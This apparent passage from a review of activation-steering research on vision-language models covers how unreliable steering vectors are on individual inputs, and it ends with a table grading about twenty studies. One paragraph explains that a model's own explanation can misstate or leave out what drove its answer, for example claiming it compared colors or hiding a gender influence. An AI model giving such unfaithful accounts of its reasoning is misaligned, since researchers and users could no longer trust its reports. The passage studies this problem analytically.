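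Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a symbol has no effect and Gemini's true share of recursive programs is 40%, about half of all sets of 20 programs will still differ from that by 10 points or more by chance. So some of the reasoning that dismissed a symbol was probably right. GPT-5.4 already used a loop every time, so the test couldn't detect a symbol that pushed it further toward loops. In one published example, GPT-5.4 reasoned that a pink X might forbid recursion and chose a loop. The researchers counted this as a false claim of influence, but the symbol may have contributed to the choice.

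These flaws don't affect the mismatch between Claude's interpretations and its programs, where the effects were as large as they could be. They also don't make explanations good evidence about steering, because an explanation is more text from the same steered model. A vector that promotes color words can make the model write "I compared the colors" even if it chose by shape. The model can also leave out something that influenced its answer, as when a salary estimate depends on a person's apparent gender. An explanation is useful as a prediction to test. If the model writes that it chose by color, the researcher can recolor the picture and see whether the answer changes.

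### Vectors that work on one input and fail on the next

A vector can pass these tests on average and still fail on many individual pictures. Researchers first studied this problem in text models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined whether vectors still work on inputs unlike those used to build them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured the effect on individual inputs. Its vectors, built from 250 examples and tested on 500, moved answers in the intended direction on average. But the answers to 29% to 43% of all samples moved the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vectors. On the six least steerable datasets, about half did.

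In the same paper, steering worked better when the differences that were averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions, so measuring their similarity can help predict the problem. If the differences have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of c, then with many pairs the average similarity between a difference and the steering vector is about √c. With c = 0.64 it is 0.8, so the vector suits most pairs reasonably well. With c = 0.04 it is only 0.2, and some pairs probably need steering in the opposite direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behavior.

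*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) also starts from the observation that a vector can work on one sample and fail on the next. It proposes replacing the single global direction with a central axis surrounded by sectors, only some of which are sensitive to steering. Whether a vector works would then depend partly on which sector the input's activation falls in.

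Vision-language models may well have similar problems. Chen and colleagues found that different groups of distance and depth questions needed nearly unrelated directions. In Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment, moving the symbol from the start of the prompt to the middle reduced its average effect on Claude from 19 percentage points to 8. A study of visual steering should therefore report both the average effect and how many items moved the wrong way. If a vector raises the color match's score by 2 on 65% of items and lowers it by 1 on the other 35%, the average is still a gain of 0.95.

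### How the steering studies did

The table sorts the main results by whether they support the claimed effect, count against it or leave it in doubt. The last column gives a test the study omitted or a question its results don't resolve.

| Study | Passed | Failed or mixed | Omitted or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavrikov and colleagues | Synonyms also worked; cue accuracy stayed high | Small shifts for coarse and fine detail | New pictures for the prompts found by search |
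| Golovanevsky et al. | Large shifts toward the picture in three models | Comparison with prompts covered attention and favored steering | A question that names no category |
| Li and colleagues | Beat a random direction; transferred to color | Little gain on count and weight | Ordinary pictures; prompts with worked examples |
| Savietto and colleagues | Questions about old, new and control objects; transfer from drawings to photographs | Shape in photographs | Conflicts between color and shape |
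| Deng and colleagues | Concepts appeared in descriptions | Blank images; high strength in late layers; geometry problems | Whether vectors add content or promote words |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Rest of the description mostly stayed accurate | Direction a pedestrian faces; any of five strengths could count | Random directions |
| Luo and colleagues | An inserted question could replace the written one | Flavor barely beat the most common answer | A direct question as the prompt |
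| Ratzlaff and colleagues | Fewer mentions of race with PAR | Mentions of gender; a prompt sometimes did better | The gap in answers between matched pictures |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Smaller gap with little loss of accuracy at low strength | Large loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL at full strength | Whether the model relies less on gender or favors answers against the stereotype |
| Xiao and colleagues | Smaller gap with similar accuracy | Removing a gender direction barely helped | Whether each separate run still depends on gender |
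| Gan and colleagues | New benchmarks; beat written instructions | The picture in the "red" test was already close to orange | Whether answer format explains part of the gain in counting |
| *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* | Beat random vectors | Larger gains on text-only benchmarks | "Yes" rates on yes/no questions |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Fewer false alarms without training on hallucination | Response bias could explain the gain on the hardest questions | The same prompt without steering |
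| Chen and colleagues (MAST) | Beat a random vector | A vector built from instructions about the image did badly | Pictures removed; options reordered |
| Riedler and colleagues | Better discrimination with a classifier | Too much caution on clear questions without it | Accuracy of descriptions beyond a small sample |
| Gandikota and Bau | Beat random heads; worked with five wordings | Weak in three models; the judge knew the target in photographs | Conflicts between attributes in one place |
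| Gandikota and colleagues | Beat random heads from the same layers | Weak for panels with the wrong shape | Weight given to color or shape in naming an object |
| Xing and colleagues | Beat marks alone | Few additional correct answers | Which attribute the model relies on |
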